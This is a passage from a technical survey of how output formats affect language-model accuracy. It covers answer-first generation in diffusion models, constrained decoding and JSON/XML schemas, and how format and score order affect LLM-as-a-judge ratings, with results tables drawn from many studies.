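Filling in positions in any order can also do harm, because a model may settle on the answer before it has worked out the reasoning printed above it. The response then looks as if the reasoning came first. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (August 2026), Yeom, Sok and colleagues recorded the step at which each token became permanent. They counted a response as answer-first if the answer became permanent before the median token of the reasoning above it.

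On 1,069 GSM8K questions, 15.9 per cent of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first in this sense. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the share to 24.5 per cent and lowered accuracy from 76.9 to 74.3 per cent. The researchers then restricted the model to fixing tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, which kept it from jumping ahead to the answer. Accuracy rose to 82.5 per cent with the original prompt and 83.2 with the added sentence.

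This restriction corrected 59.5 per cent of the errors in responses that gave the answer first under the original prompt, compared with 16.4 per cent of the other errors. But the two groups of questions may have differed in ways other than the position of the answer.

A diffusion model also benefits from writing out its reasoning. On a separate set of 247 questions, LLaDA-8B was right 45.7 per cent of the time when it gave only the answer, and 77.7 per cent when it also wrote reasoning. The model can handle a format that puts the reasoning after the answer, but it is less accurate when the format leaves no room for reasoning.

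On MATH-500 with a canvas of 256 positions, LLaDA-8B fixed 80 per cent of its reasoning tokens after the answer, and the restriction raised accuracy by 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, only 2 per cent came after the answer and the gain was 0.4 points. LLaDA-1.5, a later version, showed a similar pattern. A longer canvas reduced the problem here, but Yu and colleagues found that it made the problem worse. They used shorter canvases with the answer at the top, so the two results do not establish a single best length.

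To test the position of the answer more directly, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems with four options. They reserved 280 positions for reasoning, followed by one for the answer letter. In one condition, they prevented the model from filling in the letter until step 140, about halfway through. In a control condition, they instead held back one reasoning token that the model would otherwise have fixed at about the same time as the answer.

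| Model | No delay | One reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying the reasoning token, so an early answer does cause some errors in this layout. Dream gained the most, but it also had the most room to improve. The control does not show whether the answer's position matters because the answer resolves the problem, or only because the answer influences the rest of the text more than an average token does.

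The reserved slot itself encouraged early answers. Dream typically fixed the answer about 42 per cent of the way through generation in ordinary responses to MATH-500, but after less than 1 per cent with a reserved slot. The tasks also differed, so the slot may not be the only reason. Dream's autoregressive origins cannot fully explain its early answers either, because the same model answered much later in free-form text.

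Delaying the answer did not always improve accuracy. When Yeom and colleagues varied the size of the permitted window from 1 to 128 positions, LLaDA-8B finalized its answers at different times, but its accuracy did not clearly change. Restricting the model to a window also brought no measurable benefit on two tests of Python programming. In a programming task the code is the answer, so there is no short final answer that a model could finalize separately from the working.

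## Requiring JSON, XML or another fixed syntax

A required syntax can lower accuracy even when the reasoning comes before the answer. Developers accept the risk because software has to read the output, and a program can find the "answer" field of a JSON object far more reliably than a number somewhere in a paragraph. They may ask for the syntax in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or do both. Studies that changed several of these things at once have reached opposite conclusions about how structured output affects accuracy.

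### How constrained decoding works

At each step, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking the syntax. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (the mask) and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

q(v) = p(v) / Z if v is in V, and 0 otherwise, where Z = Σ p(v) over all v in V

Here p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and V is the set of allowed tokens. Suppose a schema requires a whole number, and the model is choosing between three tokens:

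| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| seven | 0.7 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

In this case Z is 0.3. A single masked step preserves the relative probabilities of the valid tokens, so "7" is still twice as likely as "8". Z also shows how much the mask changed the model's distribution. According to *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), this distortion is small when the model already gives valid tokens high probability and large when it doesn't. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds up the distortion over a whole output and calls the total a "projection tax".

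Over several steps, masking can change the relative probabilities of complete outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely under the model. The grammar allows 17 of the 32 strings: 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. Both digits are legal at the start, so the model writes 0 half the time, and the grammar then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, when it would have 1/17 if masking kept the valid strings equally likely.

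### What can lower accuracy

A developer who moves from free text to enforced JSON may change three things. The prompt now contains instructions about the format, which can affect what the model writes even if no software enforces them. The mask can push the model away from the text it would otherwise have written. The model may also reason less, either because the format has no field for reasoning or because the model writes less in that field.

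Fan's tests on hard competition problems suggest that format instructions can lower accuracy more than light enforcement does. GPT-4o-mini got 60 per cent right in free text and 51 per cent in the API's JSON mode, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its score fell to 34 per cent when the prompt included an unenforced schema of 1,774 characters. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, scoring 56, 51 and 40 per cent in the same three conditions.

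### The 2024 claim that stricter formats hurt reasoning

Tam and colleagues concluded in 2024 that stricter formats generally do more harm to reasoning. They compared free text with JSON requested in the prompt and with JSON mode, and averaged the results over nine versions of each prompt. These are their scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
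| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% | 84.2% | – |

The table gives the claim mixed support. The low JSON-mode scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini partly reflect the reversed fields described earlier. Llama 3 8B scored higher in JSON mode than with the looser instruction. GPT-4o mini scored 91.7 per cent when the API enforced a full schema, a stricter constraint than JSON mode.

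Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point drop on this task was probably due mostly to invalid syntax, since about 60 per cent of its JSON responses could not be parsed. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, the model scored 87.0 per cent, slightly more than in free text.

Tam and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a medical diagnosis test with 49 possible diseases rose from 41.6 per cent in free text to 84.9 per cent in JSON mode, perhaps because the restriction left fewer ways to choose a wrong answer.

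The main objection came from a company that sells structured-generation software. Kurt's *Say What You Mean* points out that the study used different prompts for free text and JSON, so it could not isolate the effect of enforcing the format. In the recorded data for Llama 3 8B, a JSON-mode prompt told the model "You must use the tool" but did not mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool.

Kurt reran the Last Letter task, which used four names per question, with a prompt that described the JSON object and included a worked example. Llama 3 8B got 73 per cent right when the JSON format was not enforced and 77 per cent when it was. With matched prompts, enforcement also helped slightly on GSM8K (from 77 to 78 per cent) and on tracking shuffled objects (from 41 to 44 per cent).

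These gains are small. Four points on the 150-question Last Letter test is about six questions. Kurt's schema also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which gave the model information about the answer as well as the format. The rerun is therefore better evidence for the complaint about unequal prompts than for the claim that structure improves performance.

Scoring can make as much difference as the format. Kurt scored the same free-text answers in three ways. A strict pattern accepted 35 per cent, the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers accepted 57 per cent, and a more flexible pattern accepted 61 per cent. Many of the answers that the strict pattern missed were correct but contained hyphens, spaces or quotation marks.

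### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) makes the comparison that the earlier dispute lacked. Each model received the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, and was also tested in free text. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a place for reasoning before the answer. The three reasoning tests were MATH-500, GPQA's graduate-level science questions and ZebraLogic's logic puzzles.

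A correct answer counted even if its format was wrong. The automatic scorer for MATH-500 missed correct answers wrapped in markup, so the researchers replaced it with a language model. This reduced the average loss on that test from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

The next table gives the average change from free text, in percentage points, with hidden reasoning switched off.

| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
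|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

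The first six models, which have open weights, account for 72 combinations of model, test and format. Paired statistical tests found a significant effect in 39 of them. In 36 of those, the effect already appeared when the prompt only asked for the format. The other three showed a loss only when the format was enforced.

Masking looks more important when measured by average loss than by the count. Across the six open-weight models, accuracy was 61.5 per cent in free text, 57.3 per cent when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7 per cent when software also enforced the format by masking. Asking for the format therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6, a little over a quarter of the total loss. But masking also raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent, so it would still be worthwhile for many applications.

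Much of the loss from the prompt may come from models reasoning less. Among about 110,000 pairs of responses, 71 per cent of the structured ones were shorter than the free-text response to the same question, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers were most likely to become wrong when the structured response was much shorter or much longer than the free-text one. At those extremes, more than 40 per cent of them became wrong, with or without masking. The researchers did not control response length directly, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that a reasoning field doesn't guarantee that the model will reason as fully as it does in free text.

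The loss extended beyond questions with short answers. Asking for LaTeX lowered writing-quality scores by about 5 to 16 points in five models. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the judge was not simply penalising how the text looked.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano performed as well or nearly as well when the prompt asked for a format, and often did better on the logic puzzles. These are small or inexpensive models from three companies, so the strongest closed models may behave differently. Their weights are closed, so it is also unclear whether training on structured output explains the result.

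GPT-5.4 nano was an exception when the API enforced grammars other than JSON. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59.4 points with XML and 28.7 with LaTeX, while enforced JSON slightly raised it. The model wrote 50 to 90 tokens instead of 130 to 200 and filled the answer with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent on the same enforced XML prompt, so the grammar itself did not make the problems unsolvable. The researchers think GPT-5.4 nano's structured-output training concentrated on JSON.

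### A proof that masking the answer does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved in October 2026 that masking cannot lower expected accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt x, the expected format and the written reasoning R must all be the same with and without the mask, and the mask must allow the correct answer Y*. If Zₜ is the value of Z at step t of writing that answer, which takes T steps, then:

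P_masked(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, so it is greater than 0 and at most 1. Dividing by their product therefore never lowers the probability of the correct answer. It raises that probability whenever the mask removes a token that had nonzero probability at any step of the correct answer.

The example of the binary strings is compatible with this. Masking raises the probability of 00000 from 1/32 to 1/2, while a string such as 10110 stays at 1/32, so no valid string becomes less likely than it was without a mask. The strings that begin with 1 do fall short of 1/17, but that is their probability under an ideal way of enforcing the grammar, not under unconstrained decoding.

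The same conclusion holds if the model always picks the most probable token. If it would write the correct answer without a mask, every token of that answer is already the most probable one at its step, and removing other tokens does not change that.

The condition that the mask must allow the correct answer is strict, because "correct" means one exact string. In the three-token example, if the scorer accepts only "7", accuracy is 20 per cent without the mask and 67 per cent with it. If the scorer also accepts "seven", accuracy is 90 per cent without the mask and still 67 per cent with it. Masking can therefore lower accuracy when the scorer accepts answers that the schema forbids. Nguyen and colleagues give the practical example of a developer who would accept JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block, in which case the schema has to allow the code block too.

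When a grammar covers the whole JSON object, the mask also applies to the text in the reasoning field, so the model may reason differently and the condition of fixed reasoning doesn't cover this case. The paper treats this common arrangement separately and concludes that the effect could be positive or negative.

### What happened in eleven models

Nguyen and colleagues also tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and SmolLM families. Ten solved the problems, and the eleventh, Qwen3-32B, converted answers in the two-pass method. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter with four or eight names, and competition problems from AIME 2026. When the prompt and expected format were the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding in the comparisons they reported.

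Some of the largest gains from enforcing a format came from fixing broken syntax. Gemma 2 9B scored 0 per cent on GSM8K when the prompt merely asked for JSON, and 86.7 per cent when the format was enforced. Only 0.2 per cent of its unconstrained outputs could be parsed, and outputs that did not parse counted as wrong. Enforcement did not change accuracy for Qwen3-8B on the eight-name task, where the model always produced valid JSON and scored 34.4 per cent with or without it.

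Constraints on the content of the answer helped more consistently than constraints on the format. In one set-up, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 per cent on Last Letter whether or not software enforced the JSON format, but 71.0 per cent when the schema also required exactly four letters. The extra constraint turned answers such as "h e n e" into "hene". It also corrected some wrong answers, as when a model listed the letters o, y, a and a but would have answered "oya" without it. Developers can add such a constraint only when they know the form of the answer in advance.

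Constraining the reasoning had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 81.9 to 84.3 per cent but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2 to 55.6 per cent.

### Why masking still lowered some scores

In *The Format Tax*, enforcing the format with software increased losses most in mathematics. For the five open-weight models other than Nemotron, the average loss on MATH-500 was 5.3 points when the prompt asked for a format and 9.4 when software also enforced it. For SmolLM3-3B with JSON, the loss grew from 11.9 to 22.8 points.

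These results do not contradict the proof, because the experiments did not meet its conditions. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, so enforcement could not raise scores just by fixing syntax, as it did for Gemma 2 9B. Their grammars also applied to the reasoning. The XML grammar for MATH-500 did not allow the signs < and > anywhere in the text, so models could not write inequalities in the normal way. For XML on MATH-500, masking increased the loss from 4.1 to 12.0 points for OLMo 3.1 32B and from 5.7 to 13.6 for OLMo 3 7B.

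JSON creates a related problem because its strings must escape line breaks and backslashes, and mathematics written in LaTeX has many backslashes. Each model also gave only one response per question, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so its reasoning varied from run to run. Chance could explain some differences in single rows, but it poorly explains why most of the differences are losses. Rerunning the test with unconstrained reasoning and a constrained answer would show how much the grammars contributed.

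Some models may also perform badly under enforcement. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three open-weight models. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in Qwen3-8B, 4.4 in gpt-oss-20b (a noisy measurement), and 25.3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The finding that the prompt causes most of the loss is therefore an average over particular models and grammars, and Llama-3.1-8B is a clear exception.

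### Valid objects with the wrong contents

A constraint can also replace errors that software detects with errors it misses. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested this in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main comparison, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters attempted simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar areas. The prompt either asked for JSON or came with an enforced schema that had room only for the answer.

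| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Output is both valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output is valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

With enforcement, a program that accepted only valid objects would have received slightly fewer correct answers and far more wrong ones. Retrying after parser errors would not help, because the wrong answers contain no syntax errors.

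Enforcing the format lowered the accuracy of both Qwen2.5 models in the main comparison. It also lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, from 39.0 to 23.7 per cent. SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate, because it often broke the format without enforcement.

In a more realistic test, Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5 per cent of the entries right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0 per cent when software enforced the schema, although all the outputs matched the schema in both cases. All 104 incorrect entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. In one, the model got the person, date, time and topic right but recorded a 30-minute meeting as lasting 180 minutes.

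This result is hard to explain by masking alone. If the model always picks its most probable token and the mask allows everything it would have written, the mask cannot change the output. The two conditions may have differed in sampling or in some detail of the software, or the decoder may have blocked outputs that the validator accepted. A validator usually ignores field order and spacing, while a constrained decoder may enforce both. Ray did not test these explanations, so the 43.5-point loss is a warning about the whole system and cannot be attributed to masking alone.

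### Comparing the remedies

The remedies all let the model reason before it produces the final object. They differ in how much of the text the constraint covers and how many tokens they use.

A reasoning field is the simplest option, since it needs only one response and no software beyond what enforces the format. In a smaller study by Ray with four small models, accuracy under an enforced schema rose from 26.8 to 36.5 per cent when the schema included a short rationale, and to 40.7 per cent when the model reasoned first and the structure was added afterwards.

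In two-pass generation, the model first answers in free text, and a second call converts the answer into the required format. Tam and colleagues found that the converted answers were nearly as accurate as the free-text ones for most models, though conversion introduced some errors for Llama 3 8B. In *The Format Tax*, two passes significantly improved accuracy over a single structured response in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. The average gain was 6.8 points.

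The second pass can still fail if the model handles the target format badly. When the prompt included a LaTeX grammar but no examples, Qwen3-8B's two-pass accuracy on the logic puzzles was 36 points below its free-text accuracy and slightly below its one-pass accuracy.

A model can also reason freely and switch to constrained output within a single response. Banerjee and colleagues, whose theorem about restrictive grammars appears earlier, built a decoding method called CRANE for this purpose:

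1. The model starts writing without constraints.
2. When it writes an opening marker such as <<, the software begins to enforce the grammar.
3. When it writes the closing marker >>, the software lifts the constraint, and the model can continue to reason.

The model may open and close several constrained passages, so the software can check intermediate expressions as well as the final one. The prompt has to teach the model to use the markers, because the software applies the grammar only after the opening marker appears. The method also needs access to the model's token scores, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

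Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on word problems whose answers are formulas with named variables. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29 per cent right both when it wrote only a constrained formula and when it reasoned without constraints, and 38 per cent with CRANE. It used an average of 159 tokens with CRANE, compared with 155 for unconstrained reasoning and 27 for the formula alone. Across nine models, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unconstrained reasoning.

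*Constrained Decoding* also compares these approaches, including InWriting, a later method that the same group introduced in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026). InWriting lets the model reason until a trigger token appears. In these experiments, the trigger was the token that normally ends the response, so the software made the model add a JSON answer when it was about to stop. The table shows accuracy with constraints on, followed by the average number of tokens written.

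| Task and model | Reasoning field in JSON | Two passes | InWriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% (129) | 74.8% (190) | 75.8% (201) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 90.9% (159) | 90.1% (174) | 91.4% (188) |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% (184) | 92.6% (259) | 93.9% (285) |
| Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% (73) | 68.9% (152) | 65.2% (157) |
| Last Letter, Qwen3-8B | 79.6% (109) | 73.5% (129) | 76.4% (138) |
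| Last Letter, Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% (132) | 91.6% (167) | 92.8% (184) |

The smallest model gained the most from reasoning outside JSON. On Last Letter, it wrote about half as many tokens inside the JSON object as it did with the other methods. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning field used the fewest tokens and was the most accurate option on Last Letter, so there is no reason to replace it without testing the alternative.

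The token counts make the two-pass method look more efficient than it is, because they exclude the text that the second model reads. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that two passes nearly double token use, and their second model, Qwen3-32B, was much larger than the models that solved the problems. InWriting added fewer than 15 tokens and needed no second call, so it is probably the best first choice for developers who control their own decoding software. The two-pass method also works with an ordinary API.

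Hidden thinking provides the same separation in models that support it. With thinking on, the open-weight models in *The Format Tax* scored at most 3 points below their free-text results on any test, averaged over the formats. Thinking raised the accuracy of structured responses by an average of 9.2 points, a larger gain than using two passes gave, but results were significantly worse in 11 of the 72 comparisons. It did not remove the loss in writing quality.

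Thinking can also leave too few tokens for the answer. OLMo 3 7B's free-text accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 69.3 to 51.7 per cent with thinking on, perhaps because its responses hit the 8,192-token limit. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) reports that short token limits left about 95 per cent of responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. The researchers then let the affected models finish reasoning and extracted the choice with a constrained second call, which made 96 to 100 per cent of their responses usable.

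## Output formats for judging, labelling and data extraction

In many systems, a model outputs a score, a label or a set of records, and a program acts on it before anyone reads it. Errors caused by the format can then go unnoticed, because the output is valid and looks like any other.

### One judgement in two formats

A judge is a language model that grades text, usually other models' answers. Developers use judges to compare models and to select training data. They can ask a judge for a rating, a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two answers, and the same judge may give conflicting results in different formats.

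In one example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The conflict is slight, since 3 is the middle of the scale. But a program that keeps every pair rated 3 or more would accept this one, while a program that keeps every "Yes" would reject it.

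The rating scale also affects how consistent model judges are and how well they agree with people. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested repeated their own verdicts less reliably on a binary scale, or on one with phrases such as "Strongly Agree", than on plain numerical scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

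To locate the source of the inconsistency, Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 on five judging tasks. They used pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings and compared the model's expected rating for each:

EV = Σ r × P(r)

Here P(r) is the probability the model gives to rating r. They estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference, then tested the estimate by restoring the most important connections. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring 200 or fewer connections recovered nearly all of the difference. For comparison, Gemma-3-12B has about 1.46 million candidate connections when it judges grammar.

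The researchers traced the circuits again with questions that required a label such as "Yes" or "No". They call the part that the rating and label circuits share the Latent Evaluator, and the parts found in only one of them the Task Formatters. In Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed were shared, 9 were specific to ratings and 5 to labels.

Ablating the shared part destroyed the models' ability to rate. In four of the five models, it also damaged factual knowledge, though on all but one test it did less damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. Rating and factual knowledge are not completely separate, since Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points on questions about clinical knowledge. In Gemma-3-12B, ablating the shared part damaged clinical knowledge more than the random ablation did.

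Another experiment tested whether the shared part holds a judgement that works in either format. The researchers recorded the shared part's activations on a prompt that led to the top rating, then copied them into a prompt that the model would normally answer with a negative label. The table shows how often the answer became positive.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Preference |
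|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%* | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.7%* | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0%* | 4.2% | – | 0% | 22.2%* |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 7.7%* |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% | 5.3%* |

Qwen2.5-7B fits the account very well. It answered "Yes" rather than "5", so the later parts of the network must have converted the copied judgement into the required label. But in 11 of the 24 combinations, the answer changed less than 10% of the time. An asterisk marks results from 26 pairs or fewer.

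Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the formatting parts, especially on the entailment task, where the model must choose among three labels. They acknowledge that the shared part may instead represent the judgement differently in each format. Their explanation is supported by the finding that pushing the activations along a single direction changed the output even on tasks where copying the whole pattern usually failed. But in their worked example this changed a rating from 3 to 4, which does not test transfer between formats. The split between judging and formatting is therefore well supported for Qwen2.5-7B but only plausible for the other models.

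If the account is right, verdicts should conflict most often on borderline texts, where a small difference in how the network converts its judgement can change the label. A test set of clearly good and clearly bad answers would miss these conflicts. To find them, a developer can grade a sample of borderline texts in both formats and compare the probabilities as well as the verdicts. When the researchers copied a yes-or-no judgement into a rating prompt, the expected rating usually rose, but the most probable rating seldom changed.

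### Forced verdicts and tied scores

Constrained decoding can make a judge give a verdict before it has reached one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* with five open-weight judges of up to 8 billion parameters, each choosing between two responses. The prompt asked for a single character. They either took the more probable of the two permitted letters as the verdict, which amounts to masking every other token, or let the judge write freely and extracted its conclusion.

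The judge saw each pair of responses in both orders. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a position rather than a response. In 924 cases, all from Qwen3 models, the judge would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. When forced to begin with one, it chose the same position twice in 89.7 per cent of these cases, compared with 47.5 per cent when it wrote freely. In 827 of those 829 forced cases, it chose the first response both times.

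Forcing a letter barely changed the judges' accuracy in most conditions because they were already close to guessing on these pairs, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem. The problem is most likely with technical questions, which the judge would otherwise work through in writing. Qwen3-8B began with a verdict in both orders for every pair from a set of short instruction-following tasks, but for only 50.6 per cent of pairs from a more technical set. Changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the figure for the technical set to 67.6 per cent.

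The check counts how often the judge's most probable first token, before masking, is a permitted verdict, so it doesn't require correct answers. Even when Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini began with a verdict letter, they concluded with the other letter in about 5.5 per cent of cases.

A coarse scale creates a different problem for software that picks the best of several answers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B grade 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. The paper calculates a scale's effective number of levels as 1 divided by the probability that two random responses receive the same score.

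| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for first place | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

The ranges cover the three judges. Random selection would match GPT-4's choice 35.7 per cent of the time. The judges mostly used multiples of five, so the scale from 0 to 100 has far fewer than 101 useful levels. When the judges can only accept or reject an answer, the software has to choose at random among the leading answers for more than three quarters of the prompts.

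Comparing answers in pairs produced fewer ties for first place but introduced position bias. In prompts with four answers, where chance would give each position 25 per cent, DeepSeek selected the last-listed answer 44.6 per cent of the time and Nemotron selected the first-listed answer 67.5 per cent of the time. Asking a judge to compare an answer with itself can expose this bias. Nemotron returned a tie in only 42.3 per cent of such comparisons.

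The effect of these differences on models trained with the selected data is less clear. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned 66 models on data selected in different ways, and selection by a judge generally beat random selection. Models scored lower when the judge had selected their data with accept-or-reject labels than with 1-to-5 ratings in all 12 comparisons, but the gaps were too small to establish that one format was better.

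### Giving the score before or after the explanation

Answering first lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks, but the evidence on judging is mixed. *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) asked four GPT models to rate the severity of problems in 25 sets of dialogues from 1 to 10. With one JSON template, GPT-4's June 2023 version gave an average score of 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first, although the reasons were similar. Swapping the fields could therefore greatly change the results of a fixed threshold, such as flagging everything above 4. The experiment had no human ratings for comparison, so it does not show which order was more accurate.

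Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared language models' judgments with human preferences. They asked the models for a verdict either directly or after writing a brief explanation, and used either the most probable score or the average weighted by probability. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the models gave scores and these were averaged this way, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases.

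Writing an explanation first may commit the judge to one line of reasoning and so remove useful uncertainty from the scores. The probabilities were always more concentrated after an explanation. With the weighted average, removing explanations raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7 to 79.3 per cent when it scored each answer separately, but lowered it from 74.2 to 68.6 per cent when it had to name the better of two answers. Comparing two answers may require more intermediate work than rating one.

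Other results are mixed. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 judge agreed more closely with people when it gave the score first. Scoring first also cut the output from about 150 tokens to 10, because the researchers needed only the score. But *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when they gave a verdict without an explanation.

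*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found that putting the justification before the verdict changed fact-checking accuracy only slightly. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69.7 to 72.5 per cent and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 89.5 to 88.0. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B settled on its verdict within the first few steps in either order. Delaying the verdict until 90 per cent of the reasoning was in place lowered its accuracy from 86.2 to 71.9 per cent, although delaying the answer had helped on mathematics problems.

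These results suggest that a score-first format will fail mainly on comparisons that need working out, such as two long solutions to a mathematics problem, and that an explanation-first format is more likely to miss small differences between answers of similar quality. Developers can check both predictions by using each order to grade a sample with known human preferences, and separating the results for hard comparisons and near-ties. The order also matters if people will later rely on the explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes that judges first collect evidence for each criterion, with quotations, and then score using only those notes, without being able to edit them.

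### Where to put the definitions of labels

Labelling often fits a strict format more easily than reasoning does. Tam and colleagues (2024) tested three models on four classification tasks, and JSON mode was more accurate than free text in 9 of the 12 combinations. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on all four tasks, for example from 72.7 to 78.1 per cent at classifying stereotypes. The largest drop was on financial texts, where Llama 3 8B fell from 60.3 to 54.8 per cent. JSON mode does not restrict the choice of label, so a smaller range of possible answers may not fully explain the gains. Part of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to extract.

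A schema can also contain instructions in its field descriptions. A developer can define the labels in those descriptions, in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), or in the user's message. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* compared these three locations in August 2026 using six models, four of them with reasoning both off and at a medium setting.

The models classified 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." gives a conclusion and then a reason. The four labels were invented words such as "tomil", so the models could not guess their meanings. In another condition, the system prompt defined the labels correctly, but the schema assigned the definitions to the wrong labels. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

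| Model and reasoning setting | Schema | System prompt | User prompt | System prompt right, schema wrong | Schema plus reasoning field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4, off | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5, off | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
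| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
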